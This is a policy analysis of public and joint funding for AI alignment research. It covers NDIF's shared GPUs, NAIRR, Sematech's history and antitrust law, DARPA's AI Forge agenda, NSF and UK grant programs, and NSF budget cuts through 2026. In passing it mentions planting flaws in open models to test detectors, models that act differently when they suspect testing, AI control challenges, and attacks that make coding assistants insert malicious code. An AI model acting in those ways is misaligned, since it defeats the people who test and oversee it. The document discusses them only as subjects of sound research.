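The facility is small, with one machine that has eight H200 GPUs and six machines that have four older A40s each. The eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so those GPUs could not hold DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion, at the same time. NDIF loads these two models when someone needs them and keeps smaller ones ready. NDIF's team page lists three software engineers.

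### General access mostly serves other research

Shared computing is a slow way to help alignment if most users work on something else. MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot* reports that the pilot's first call asked for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But the 35 projects it chose included mapping permafrost and identifying farm pests as well as work on language model safety, according to DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

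NSF's announcements give totals for projects, students and states, but not for safety or alignment work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, two of them related to safety. One is NDIF, and the other tests whether an attacker can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. The remaining three deal with farm pests, cancer treatment and a simulation in which AI systems untie knots. NSF picked these examples for publicity, so they can't be used to estimate the share of projects that work on safety.

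General access to shared computers can support a good deal of alignment work even if alignment gets a small share of the hours, as long as reviewers accept the projects and the machines suit them. According to NVIDIA, a chemistry team used a 40-GPU cluster and another 200,000 GPU hours to train models of molecules. A safety study that only runs an existing model might need a hundredth of that.

Officials who want to steer research toward alignment have two better options than adding general capacity. One is to reserve some computing time for alignment research, though applicants would then have a reason to relabel their work, as agencies did in budget crosscuts. The other is to pay for equipment that is useful mainly for the neglected work. MOSIS was of little use to anyone who was not designing a chip, and NDIF is built for people who want to look inside a model, so neither needs a committee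 to decide whether each project belongs to the field.

### Open models may differ from the strongest private ones

NDIF's largest models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, came out in July 2024 and January 2025, so they are well behind the leading private ones. Some problems may appear only in stronger models. For example, researchers can't learn how to handle a model that often suspects it is being tested by studying a weaker one that never does. Private developers also use unpublished training methods, which could produce different internal mechanisms.

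This objection is serious when researchers use open models to draw conclusions about a particular private model, but weaker when they use them to develop methods. Researchers can deliberately train a flaw into an open model, and other teams can repeat the experiment on the same model. Few companies would allow this with their best model. Some methods have also carried over to private models. Researchers first tried sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into more understandable parts, on very small language models, and in 2024 Anthropic applied them to one of its commercial models. Many people also use open models, so their faults are worth finding even if private models do not share them.

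A funder can check how well a method carries over to newer models by testing it on several generations of open models. If it works on three generations but less well on each newer one, researchers should expect problems when they use it on a stronger private model.

Companies could also let outsiders examine private models directly. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say their system could run on a company's own computers, so researchers would send their programs to the model and the parameters would never leave. Anthropic built an internal tool called Garçon for similar work, but each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. Detailed records of internal activity might help a rival imitate a model, so a company would probably limit how much a researcher could take away. AI Forge offers its teams credits for models and computing, but credits for ordinary use do not let researchers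 examine a model's internal activity.

### What a facility reserved for interpretability would need

A reserved facility would need enough memory to keep several of the largest open models loaded. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, which nearly fills 16 H200s, so four such models would need 64. The facility would also need machines for training, because NDIF's present hardware could not plant a flaw in a very large model by retraining all of it. Full retraining can take 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model, which would fill 114 H200s before counting working space. With 512 GPUs, the facility could run perhaps three such training jobs at once.

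The table gives a rough yearly budget, assuming that a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent and an employee costs $250,000 a year.

| Purpose | Resources | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping four large models loaded | 64 GPUs | $1.7 million |
| Retraining models | 512 GPUs | $13.5 million |
| Engineering and user support | 15 people | $3.8 million |
| Total | | $19 million |

This is about 8% of what NSF's shared computing office spent in fiscal 2025. If money is short, the funder should cut the training machines first. The other two items cost $5.5 million together and would let many more people study existing models. A few groups could still apply for training time on NAIRR.

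The engineers would have to check the shared software constantly, because one mistake could spoil many experiments. This happened at MOSIS when someone at a mask company retyped a file by hand and swapped one layer between two dies. The dies carried identical test circuits, so every test passed, but the users' chips did not work. An interpretability facility could guard against such errors by regularly running experiments with known answers, including some on models with planted flaws.

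A shared computing cluster for alignment research could base its access rules on NSFNET's. A short acceptable use policy might allow any experiment that examines or changes a model's internals, provided the researcher will publish the results, and bar people who only want free use of a chatbot. Small experiments would then need no review. Reviewers would still have to compare proposals for large training jobs, and the reviewers should include skeptics of the most popular methods.

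A common format for experiments would let researchers move their work from one model to another, much as TCP/IP let different campuses join one network. NNsight's format is a reasonable starting point, but the facility should also let people run code that does not fit it. Otherwise researchers might neglect methods that the software makes difficult.

The facility would also need agreements with AI companies about which of their models' internal values outsiders could record and whether the companies could delay publication. A delay of a few weeks to fix a security flaw would be reasonable, but a right to block an embarrassing result would defeat much of the purpose. Companies may refuse, so the funder should make sure the facility is worth its cost with open models alone.

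Finally, the budget has to include replacement machines. NAIRR's pilot began with most of its computing power on a supercomputer that was about to be shut down, and an interpretability facility that bought its GPUs only once would soon be unable to hold new models. Renting some of its GPUs would cost more per hour but would let the facility change its hardware as models grow.

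## Joint programs: Sematech, AI Forge and the UK Alignment Project

When a government shares the cost of research with companies or donors, the partners must agree on who chooses what to study. At Sematech, the American chip consortium, the member companies chose, and they paid at least half the cost. In AI Forge, federal agencies wrote the agenda after consulting AI companies. The UK's Alignment Project takes money from AI companies, but a government institute chooses the problems. This choice is sensitive in alignment research because the companies that know most about advanced models may also have the most to lose from an honest study of them.

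### Sematech's members and their dues

Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip production in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that this could threaten national security. That August a group of American companies formed Sematech to improve how they made chips. It soon had 14 members, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Congress let the Defense Department contribute $100 million a year toward a budget of about $200 million, and the members had to supply at least half. The federal share eventually came to about $850 million, according to the National Academies.

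Each Sematech member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Most of the ten nonmembers that GAO interviewed for *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) said they were too small to afford the dues.

Members also lent engineers to Sematech, usually for two years. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), they held back their best people at first. Executives on Sematech's technical advisory board later rated the visiting engineers highly, though these executives came from the companies that had sent the engineers.

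Congress wanted the companies to lead, so it limited the Defense Department's power to change the research program. DARPA, which oversaw the federal money, attended board meetings but was not a member. DARPA still had some influence, because Sematech needed its approval to get paid. Before releasing funds in May 1988, DARPA made Sematech promise a detailed operating plan and agree to spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research.

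Once the companies began to talk, many discovered they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. AI companies may well be in the same position with their unpublished safety tests, but they can't know until they compare them.

### The turn from chipmaking to equipment

Sematech first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mostly on building and running a factory to test new manufacturing methods. In 1989 an internal study found that members meant to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their own advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate, many suppliers might not survive. Sematech dropped its work on testing and packaging chips and paid equipment makers to improve their machines instead. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, and it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. GAO concluded that if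 Sematech had studied the suppliers carefully at the start, it would have shifted the money sooner and might have built a cheaper factory.

The change divided the members. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that Sematech had been founded to develop better manufacturing processes and was now giving cash to equipment companies. Sematech put $75 million into one such company, GCA, an American maker of the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, but GCA closed anyway. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

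Sematech corrected its agenda within about two years because its members bought the equipment and could see the suppliers weakening. A consortium of AI companies would probably notice a fault in a shared testing method just as quickly, but it would have less reason to notice a problem that affected only people outside it.

### Members spent less on their own research

Sematech's members should have spent more on research in total if they used it to commit one another to work that would benefit the whole industry, and less if they used it to avoid duplicating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members with nonmembers from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each company's usual spending, its age and industry-wide changes. Membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales, depending on the method. In 1991 that amounted to about $300 million,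 even after counting the members' dues. The data covered 71 companies but only six of the 14 members, because they excluded companies, such as IBM, whose main business was not chips.

Irwin and Klenow also give a simple model of the savings. A member's effective research is its own spending plus 2θS, where S is the sum of all members' dues, the 2 reflects the federal match, and θ is how much of its own research spending a member can replace with each dollar that Sematech spends. If 14 identical members each pay 1% of sales in dues, each member's total research spending, including dues, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4% of sales, the middle of the estimates, implies that θ is about 0.09.

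A dollar spent by Sematech therefore replaced only 9 cents of research at any one company, but about $1.20 across all 14. By this calculation, the members would have saved slightly more than they spent even without the government's half. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that they did keep paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

Irwin and Klenow concluded that the companies were mainly sharing research, which they had ample private incentive to do without a subsidy. Flamm and Wang disagree. In standard economic models, companies that jointly commit to research can end up spending less if little of their knowledge spills over to rivals, so we can't infer their motive from a fall in spending. Flamm and Wang also cite Kenneth Arrow's argument that an inventor may have too little incentive to invest even when no knowledge spills over. Both points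 weaken the case against the subsidy. Their objection that the measured fall was only marginally significant is less convincing, since Irwin and Klenow's main estimates were all more than 2.5 times their standard errors.

Members cut their research spending by roughly three times the government's contribution, so the industry may have spent about $200 million a year less on research overall. That is a good result if the industry learned just as much. But a government that wants companies to do more alignment research should not assume a joint program will increase the total amount. Companies that share the cost of testing may spend the savings on making their models more capable.

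### Whether Sematech rescued the industry

American chip makers regained market share while Sematech was operating, and one member called the consortium "a key ingredient" in the recovery. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed that better manufacturing had saved it $200 million to $300 million.

At the same time, the dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement limited Japanese competition. Demand also shifted from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors, where American companies led. Irwin and Klenow point out that the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when Sematech had barely started work. In July 1992 another GAO report, *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*, found it unclear how much credit the consortium deserved.

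Sematech helped its members work with their suppliers. Of 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed, 23 said relations had improved since members adopted common guidelines in 1990. The evidence that Sematech rescued the whole industry is much weaker, and nobody has a good estimate of what the public gained for its $850 million.

### The 1984 antitrust law and the AI companies' safety talks

Competitors who do research together risk breaking antitrust law, because they could use the same meetings to fix prices or hold back products. A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the financial harm it caused. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development* says that this legal risk had discouraged joint research in the United States, and that the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 made Sematech possible.

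Under the Act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's effects on competition rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Companies can also register a venture with the government within 90 days of signing the agreement. If they later lose a case over registered activities, they pay only actual damages instead of three times that amount. The government publishes the members' names and the venture's purpose.

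The Act covers joint experiments, tests and the exchange of results. It generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' own research, or exchanges of prices and costs that the joint research does not require. Sematech avoided both problems because it sold no chips and left its members free to do any other research.

The Act's limits matter to a 2026 dispute over whether AI companies may discuss safety with one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal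 agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

Whether companies need a waiver depends on what they discuss. Two companies comparing methods for finding hidden goals could probably register a venture under the 1984 Act now. If they agreed to delay their next models, the Act would give them little or no protection, because they would be restricting what each does on its own. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is probably enough for joint alignment research, though not for a joint slowdown.

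### How AI Forge got its agenda

The White House chose AI Forge's three research areas in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The challenges within each area came largely from the workshop in January 2026, where eight AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA, the participants agreed on the challenges. The agenda published in June lists 15, five in each area.

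In interpretability, DARPA asks researchers to:

- predict from a model's internal mechanisms how it will behave under stress;
- trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals;
- automate the writing of explanations, and check that they are true;
- explain why an AI agent took a particular sequence of actions;
- evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts.

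The robustness challenges include protecting a group of AI agents when an attacker has taken over some of them, and securing systems that keep learning while in use. Another is to develop tests that officials could rely on when deciding whether to deploy a system.

DARPA said it would revise the agenda every six months. The second version, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges in four areas. Interpretability went from five challenges to two, which are about predicting failures and establishing their causes. AI control has three and adversarial robustness has two. The other two are in a new area, AI assurance, and one of them is about verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise.

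Verifying such results is close to the center of alignment research, because it is hard to train an AI system to do work honestly if people cannot check that work. The June agenda also included finding ways to test whether AI systems that judge other systems' work are reliable. AI Forge could therefore fund work that most alignment researchers would consider part of their field.

### Who can enter AI Forge

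DARPA began in June by asking universities what research they could do. Each could send one response, approved by a senior official, and nearly 130 did. In the competition, each university can likewise submit only one abstract, on one challenge. If a university sends two, reviewers read only the first that meets the rules.

This limit keeps the number of abstracts manageable and stops a few famous universities from taking most of the awards. But it also means university administrators make the first selection, before any subject expert compares the ideas. If a university has three strong interpretability groups, only one can lead an entry. The other two can join teams led by other universities, because those entries do not count against their own university's limit.

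One principal investigator leads each project and must spend at least 20% of their working time on it. GovSignals says that the principal investigator and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on a temporary work visa can be a technical lead. But every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and get DARPA's approval before taking part in the pitch. More than half of new American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas, so these rules will slow down many of the best teams.

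Only universities and military academies can lead projects. Independent nonprofits do a good deal of alignment research, and a university may bring one in as a subcontractor if Riverside Research approves. National laboratories cannot take part.

DARPA also asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen. A fast legal office is useful in a 12-month project, but its speed doesn't indicate the quality of the research.

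AI Forge expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change it. Sematech, by contrast, at first made suppliers wait a year before selling nonmembers equipment developed with its help, and licensed its inventions only to members for two years. It dropped these restrictions after nonmembers and suppliers objected. AI Forge's rule suits publicly funded research better, because small developers can use the results as easily as large ones.

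In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped awards at $1.5 million including overhead, though the program provides computing and model credits separately. If overhead adds 55% to a university's direct costs, about $970,000 of the maximum award remains for research. That might pay for part of two professors' time, three postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students for a year.

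### No announced awards by December 2026

AI Forge had no publicly recorded awards as of early December 2026. In August, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Its front page still listed no winners in late November, but the page may have been out of date, since it still listed October 23 as the date for a new schedule. DARPA may have chosen teams, or even signed agreements, without announcing them.

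If the first projects begin in January 2027, their final demonstrations will take place around January 2028, two and a half years after the Action Plan. That is quick for a federal program but slow for a field where DARPA rewrites its list of problems twice a year.

### What a team can finish in a year

A 12-month project suits a team that already has its people and methods. Such a team could train models with planted flaws, compare existing detectors on them and release the results as a shared test. It could also repeat a promising experiment on larger models, work that universities can rarely afford without the computing credits that AI Forge offers. Each project ends with a demonstration to the Governing Council, where the team can show a working tool or a set of scores.

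Theoretical research fits poorly into a one-year schedule, just as it fits poorly with Heilmeier's midterm and final exams. Short awards are also a poor way to bring new people into the field, because doctoral students take about five years to train and a professor cannot responsibly recruit one with a single year of funding. Universities will therefore mostly use the awards to redirect people they already employ.

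DARPA could reduce these problems by offering a second year to projects that do well. So far it has only said that universities may enter later cycles with revised ideas if these fit the current challenges. A team whose proposal for automating explanations lost in the first cycle might therefore find its challenge no longer listed.

The frequent revisions also let officials drop a problem that a company has just solved, or add one that appeared with the latest models. The manager of the Safeguarded AI program had to abandon an £18 million competition to make a similar change. But a program that changes its problems every six months should not be the only source of money for questions that take five years to answer.

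### What a national-security program leaves out

GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors of AI Forge, and all except NSF and NIST's AI center are military or intelligence organizations. These organizations plan to use AI systems where mistakes can kill people, so they have good reason to pay for reliable explanations and tests. They also expect enemies to attack their systems, which gives them reason to fund work on robustness. Much of this research would help civilians too, since a method that predicts when a model will fail could be as useful in a hospital as on a ship.

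NSF says the program's hypothesis is that its research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A funder with that aim is more likely to ask how to make a system ready for use than whether anyone should use it. DARPA, for example, takes the position in its agenda that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and challenges researchers to secure systems that keep learning. Some alignment researchers would rather find out whether a system that keeps changing after its safety tests can be trusted at all. They probably couldn't study this under DARPA's challenge and would need other funding.

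The remit also leaves out problems with no clear military use, such as the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers. This omission would matter less if NSF paid for such work through its ordinary grants, and more if NSF officials came to regard AI Forge as their contribution to AI safety and cut back elsewhere.

### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

In February 2023, NSF announced a $20 million program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote that the announcement had taken a year of negotiation.

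NSF selected the projects by peer review. Its call for proposals excluded work that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary tasks. For example, a proposal to make a medical model more accurate would not qualify, but one to detect when the model was facing an unfamiliar disease could. This rule helped keep money from going to research that companies already had good reason to fund, but it relied on reviewers to distinguish safety research from capability research.

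NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023. The projects varied widely, and several were about robots and vehicles. At the University of Virginia, Amar Kulkarni and colleagues trained simulated cars to cause collisions with a self-driving car on a two-lane highway. The simulated cars caused a crash in more than 90% of trials, and retraining the self-driving car on these failures reduced its collision rate by 26%. Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked on a problem closer to interpretability. Its HaloScope method uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is false. It is trained on answers that nobody has labeled as true or false.

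These results are sound, but the Virginia study is about a kind of safety that engineers were studying long before alignment became a field. A broad call judged by peer review would predictably fund such work, because many more experts on safe robots than on hidden goals in language models were available to write and review proposals. Open Philanthropy's money helped create a program that NSF might not have started alone, but it did not make alignment the program's focus.

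### The UK Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had announced about 60 projects in eight countries.

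The institute's researchers wrote the agenda, dividing alignment into questions that specialists in other fields, such as complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, could recognize. A complexity theorist, for example, could study whether a person with limited time can judge a debate between two AI systems that have far more knowledge. This approach addresses the shortage of alignment researchers by trying to attract people who have never worked on the subject.

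Applicants first sent a short outline, and the institute invited some of them to submit full proposals for expert review. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and fewer than one in 13 succeeded. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects also receive computing credits. If the whole £27 million went to 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. The £27 million would also pay for about 24 AI Forge projects at the maximum size.

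With many small grants, the institute can try several theories at once, including some that its own staff doubt. But £450,000 does not pay for much engineering, so a team that needs to retrain a very large model would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

Most of the projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their research. The number of applications suggests that a lack of interested researchers was not the only reason for low spending on alignment theory, but it does not show how many rejected proposals deserved funding. The institute could help other funders by publishing how many proposals its reviewers rated highly but it could not afford to fund.

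### How companies influence a public agenda

The four programs divided control in different ways.

| Program | Who paid | Who set the agenda | Who chose the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sematech | Member companies and the Defense Department | Member companies | Member companies |
| AI Forge | Federal agencies | Federal agencies, after a workshop with AI companies | A Governing Council |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and Open Philanthropy | NSF | NSF, advised by peer reviewers |
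| UK Alignment Project | Governments, AI companies and philanthropies | The AI Security Institute | The institute, advised by expert reviewers |

Sematech's members had to put their own money into the projects they chose, which gave them a reason not to waste it. AI Forge's published terms don't require this, so an AI company could recommend a problem without risking anything if the research failed. Requiring companies to match public funding would fix that, but it would also exclude many of the problems that most need public money. Companies might pay half the cost of a common test for planted flaws, but they would be unlikely to do the same for a study of how often their models deceive customers.

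Seeking consensus can have a similar effect. Suppose eight companies can each veto any problem on a list, and they decide independently. If each has a 10% chance of objecting to an ordinary problem, that problem has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of surviving. If each has a 30% chance of objecting to a more embarrassing problem, its chance of surviving is about 6%. DARPA has not said that any company had a veto at its workshop, but officials who want everyone to agree may drop a disputed problem without being asked.

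AI Forge also offers companies benefits that could conflict with the public interest. DARPA tells them that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. The companies know a great deal about how to design tests for such systems, but they may later have to pass the tests that come out of this work, so they would gain from easy ones. DARPA also warned universities in its request for information that company representatives who joined the forum might see their responses. That could help a company find researchers to work with or hire.

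GovSignals has not listed the Governing Council's members on AI Forge's public pages. DARPA should publish their names and employers, and members should not vote on projects that would test their employer's models. Officials could write the first draft of each agenda before they meet the companies, then publish the companies' comments so that readers could see which problems had been dropped and ask why.

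The Alignment Project shows that AI companies will sometimes pay for research they do not choose. OpenAI gave its money after the institute had written the agenda and received the applications, and said that its grant would not influence the selection. But OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the first-round fund, so the institute now has a reason to keep the company satisfied. One of the project's original advisers, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has been on OpenAI's board since 2024. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and there is no evidence that this one affected any grant.

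The institute could protect itself by asking donors for multi-year commitments before it announces which projects it will fund. It could also use only government money for research that examines a donor's own models. A company that disliked the results could then decline to renew its donation, but it could not stop the study.

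## How budgets and politics end research programs

Lines of alignment research need to outlast changes in leadership, budget and fashion, because a doctoral student takes about five years to train and the official funding the work may leave after three. Federal computing research has gone through several sharp reversals since 1969, and the lines of research that survived could usually turn to another funder.

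### The Mansfield Amendment and the speech understanding program

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research that lacked a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, wanted civilian agencies such as NSF to pay for general science. A year later Congress relaxed the rule, so that a project needed only to have a potential military use in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

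The department judged that only a few percent of its projects failed the original test. But ARPA's managers had learned that Congress might ask what any project was for, and they kept asking researchers this after the strict rule lapsed.

Some research found a new funder. In 1972 NSF took over 12 university materials science laboratories that ARPA had supported, and it still funds their successors. AI researchers had no similar alternative, because DARPA paid for most of the work at the leading AI laboratories and NSF's computing budget was small.

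The Mansfield Amendment can't fully explain the AI cuts of the mid-1970s, though it is often blamed for them. DARPA began one of its largest AI programs, on speech understanding, in 1971, after the amendment passed. It planned to spend about $15 million over five years on a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time.

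Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met these targets in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95% of the test sentences. Harpy stored every sentence its grammar allowed as a path through a network of about 15,000 points, and followed only the paths that best matched the sound. This made it accurate, but it could not interpret sentences outside its narrow grammar, and processing a sentence took far longer than saying it.

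Harpy met the program's goals, and the researchers expected another five years of funding, but DARPA ended the program. The officials who set those goals had left. George Heilmeier, by then DARPA's director, wanted military results, and a slow system with a tiny grammar had no obvious military user.

DARPA stayed out of speech research until the mid-1980s, and the work continued mainly because companies wanted it. James Baker developed a statistical method for recognizing speech while he was a student at Carnegie Mellon. He went to IBM and later founded a speech software company with his wife, Janet. No company has a comparable commercial reason to continue work on alignment theory.

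### DARPA's turn from university computing, 2001 to 2004

Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, favored shorter deadlines and work closer to military use. University computer scientists complained that the agency was abandoning them, and in 2005 DARPA gave the Senate Armed Services Committee its figures on funding for university computer science.

| Fiscal year | DARPA's computer science spending | Amount to universities | Universities' share |
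|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $546 million | $214 million | 39% |
| 2002 | $571 million | $207 million | 36% |
| 2003 | $613 million | $173 million | 28% |
| 2004 | $583 million | $123 million | 21% |

DARPA gave several reasons, as John Markoff reported in the New York Times that April. It was relying more on companies and doing more secret work after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress had also ended Total Information Awareness, a program for searching personal records, because of privacy concerns. Tether told a House committee that DARPA now preferred projects that combined several disciplines, so the computer science figures left out some university work.

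That reply explains part of the fall, but universities also received less of the funding for work that DARPA itself called computer science. Total spending rose by 7%, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the change. A budget table for alignment research should therefore show who receives the money as well as the total.

Many of the researchers turned to NSF. Proposals to its computing office rose from 2,000 in 1999 to about 6,500 in 2004, when the office could fund only roughly 15% of them. Regina Dugan, who succeeded Tether in 2009, set out to repair DARPA's relations with universities, but by then a student who had started a doctorate in 2001 would have finished it and found a job elsewhere.

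### NSF's budget and grants since 2025

NSF took in researchers after both of these reversals, but since 2025 it has itself faced the deepest proposed cuts. The table shows what the President requested, what Congress enacted and what NSF committed to awards. President Biden made the fiscal 2025 request, and President Trump made the other two.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
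| NSF: requested | $10.2 billion | $3.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| NSF: enacted | $9.06 billion | $8.75 billion | Undecided |
| NSF: committed | $8.17 billion | $6.3 billion by September 17 | Too early |
| Computing: requested | Over $1 billion | $346 million | $346 million |
| Computing: enacted | No separate amount | No separate amount | Undecided |
| Computing: committed | $945 million | Under $940 million planned | Too early |

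In fiscal 2025 the total held up fairly well, but NSF made only about 8,800 new research grants, down from 11,000 the year before, according to Briefly's *Science*, a summary of the journal's analysis. Computing also did far better than the later requests would suggest. NSF's computing office committed $945 million that year (White House, 2026), compared with $982 million in 2024 (GovInfo).

Fiscal 2026 was much worse, although Congress had rejected the President's cut. Two weeks before the year ended, NSF had made 6,200 grants, down from 8,600 at the same point in 2025, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (Political Wire, 2026).

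Partway through the year, a June 18 memo told managers in one NSF unit that their budget would be 30% below its 2025 level of $260 million (van Deelen, 2026). It also told them to withdraw awards they had already recommended, and not to tell the researchers. NSF employees suspected that the agency wanted the money for its new X-Labs initiative, but NSF has not explained the cuts. It says it is investing in basic research and making larger, longer awards, and it has announced 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational work.

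Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate, or main division, by more than 5% from its 2024 level. *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), an opinion piece by a longtime advocate for the agency, says NSF's 2026 plan cut all six traditional research directorates by more than that. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) gives the computing directorate's 2024 budget as $989 million, so its planned 2026 budget must have been under $940 million.

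The President's budget requests protect AI but not the rest of computing. For fiscal 2026, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows a request of $655 million across the agency, slightly more than in 2024, and lists explainability and robustness among the subjects. The computing office's part of this would fall from $342 million to $285 million, while its funding for everything other than AI would fall from $647 million in 2024 to about $62 million, a cut of 90%. Alignment theory draws on complexity theory, cryptography and other subjects outside AI, so a budget that favors AI could still weaken it.

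Cancellations got more attention than the shortage of new grants. In April 2025 NSF terminated more than 1,000 awards, many of them for work the administration linked to diversity programs or misinformation (Mother Jones, 2025). By late May it had canceled more than 1,600 grants, worth about $1.5 billion (The Daily Climate, *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*). But Brass (2026), in *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director*, estimates that the cancellations affected only about 2% of awards outside education and the social sciences, and that NSF restored perhaps a third of those. A computer scientist was therefore much more likely to miss out on a new grant than to lose an existing one.

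Whether a grant survives could depend more on the researcher's employer than on the research. NSF terminated about 75% of Harvard's research grants in a dispute between the university and the administration, and Harvard sued, according to Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*. If a funder supports work on an alignment problem at only one university, a similar dispute could end all the work it funds on that problem.

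NSF has also lost people who could speak up for a new field. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reports that the agency has about a third fewer staff than in January 2025 and that the White House dismissed its entire governing board in April 2026. Brass says that NSF no longer replaces its rotators, researchers on loan from universities who run programs for a few years. A career official can manage a program on AI but is less likely to know which of the field's new questions are worth funding.

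### The Genesis Mission pays for using AI in science

In November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up scientific research. It had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion, to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Taking the money from existing agencies probably leaves less for other research. The government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

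NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) describes the agency's part as AI systems that run experiments, new scientific methods that use AI, and very large datasets. It does not mention alignment, though some projects may help with it indirectly. For example, a laboratory that lets an AI system choose experiments needs to know whether the system reports its failures honestly, and finding out would be alignment research. But a team with a contract to discover new materials has little reason to study that question beyond what its project requires.

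The White House could change this cheaply by reserving part of each large award for outside researchers to test whether the AI system does what the scientists intend. A 2% reserve across the whole $5 billion would provide $100 million, five times the budget of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). How soon they can affect NSF's budget depends partly on the outgoing Congress. A stopgap law funds the agency until December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would give NSF $7 billion, and the Senate bill would give it $8.8 billion.

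If the two chambers agree on a full-year spending law in December, the new Congress's first full budget will be for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. If they pass another stopgap lasting into 2027, the new members can also help settle the fiscal 2027 budget.

Congress could act sooner on the money NSF withheld. NSF's research appropriations normally last two years, so the agency can still spend its fiscal 2026 money until September 30, 2027. Committees can hold hearings from January, demand a spending plan and ask GAO whether NSF broke the law.

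The new Congress could also strengthen the 5% limit that NSF exceeded by writing it into the spending law. Congress often puts such limits in a statement that accompanies the law, and agencies have more room to ignore the statement than the law itself.

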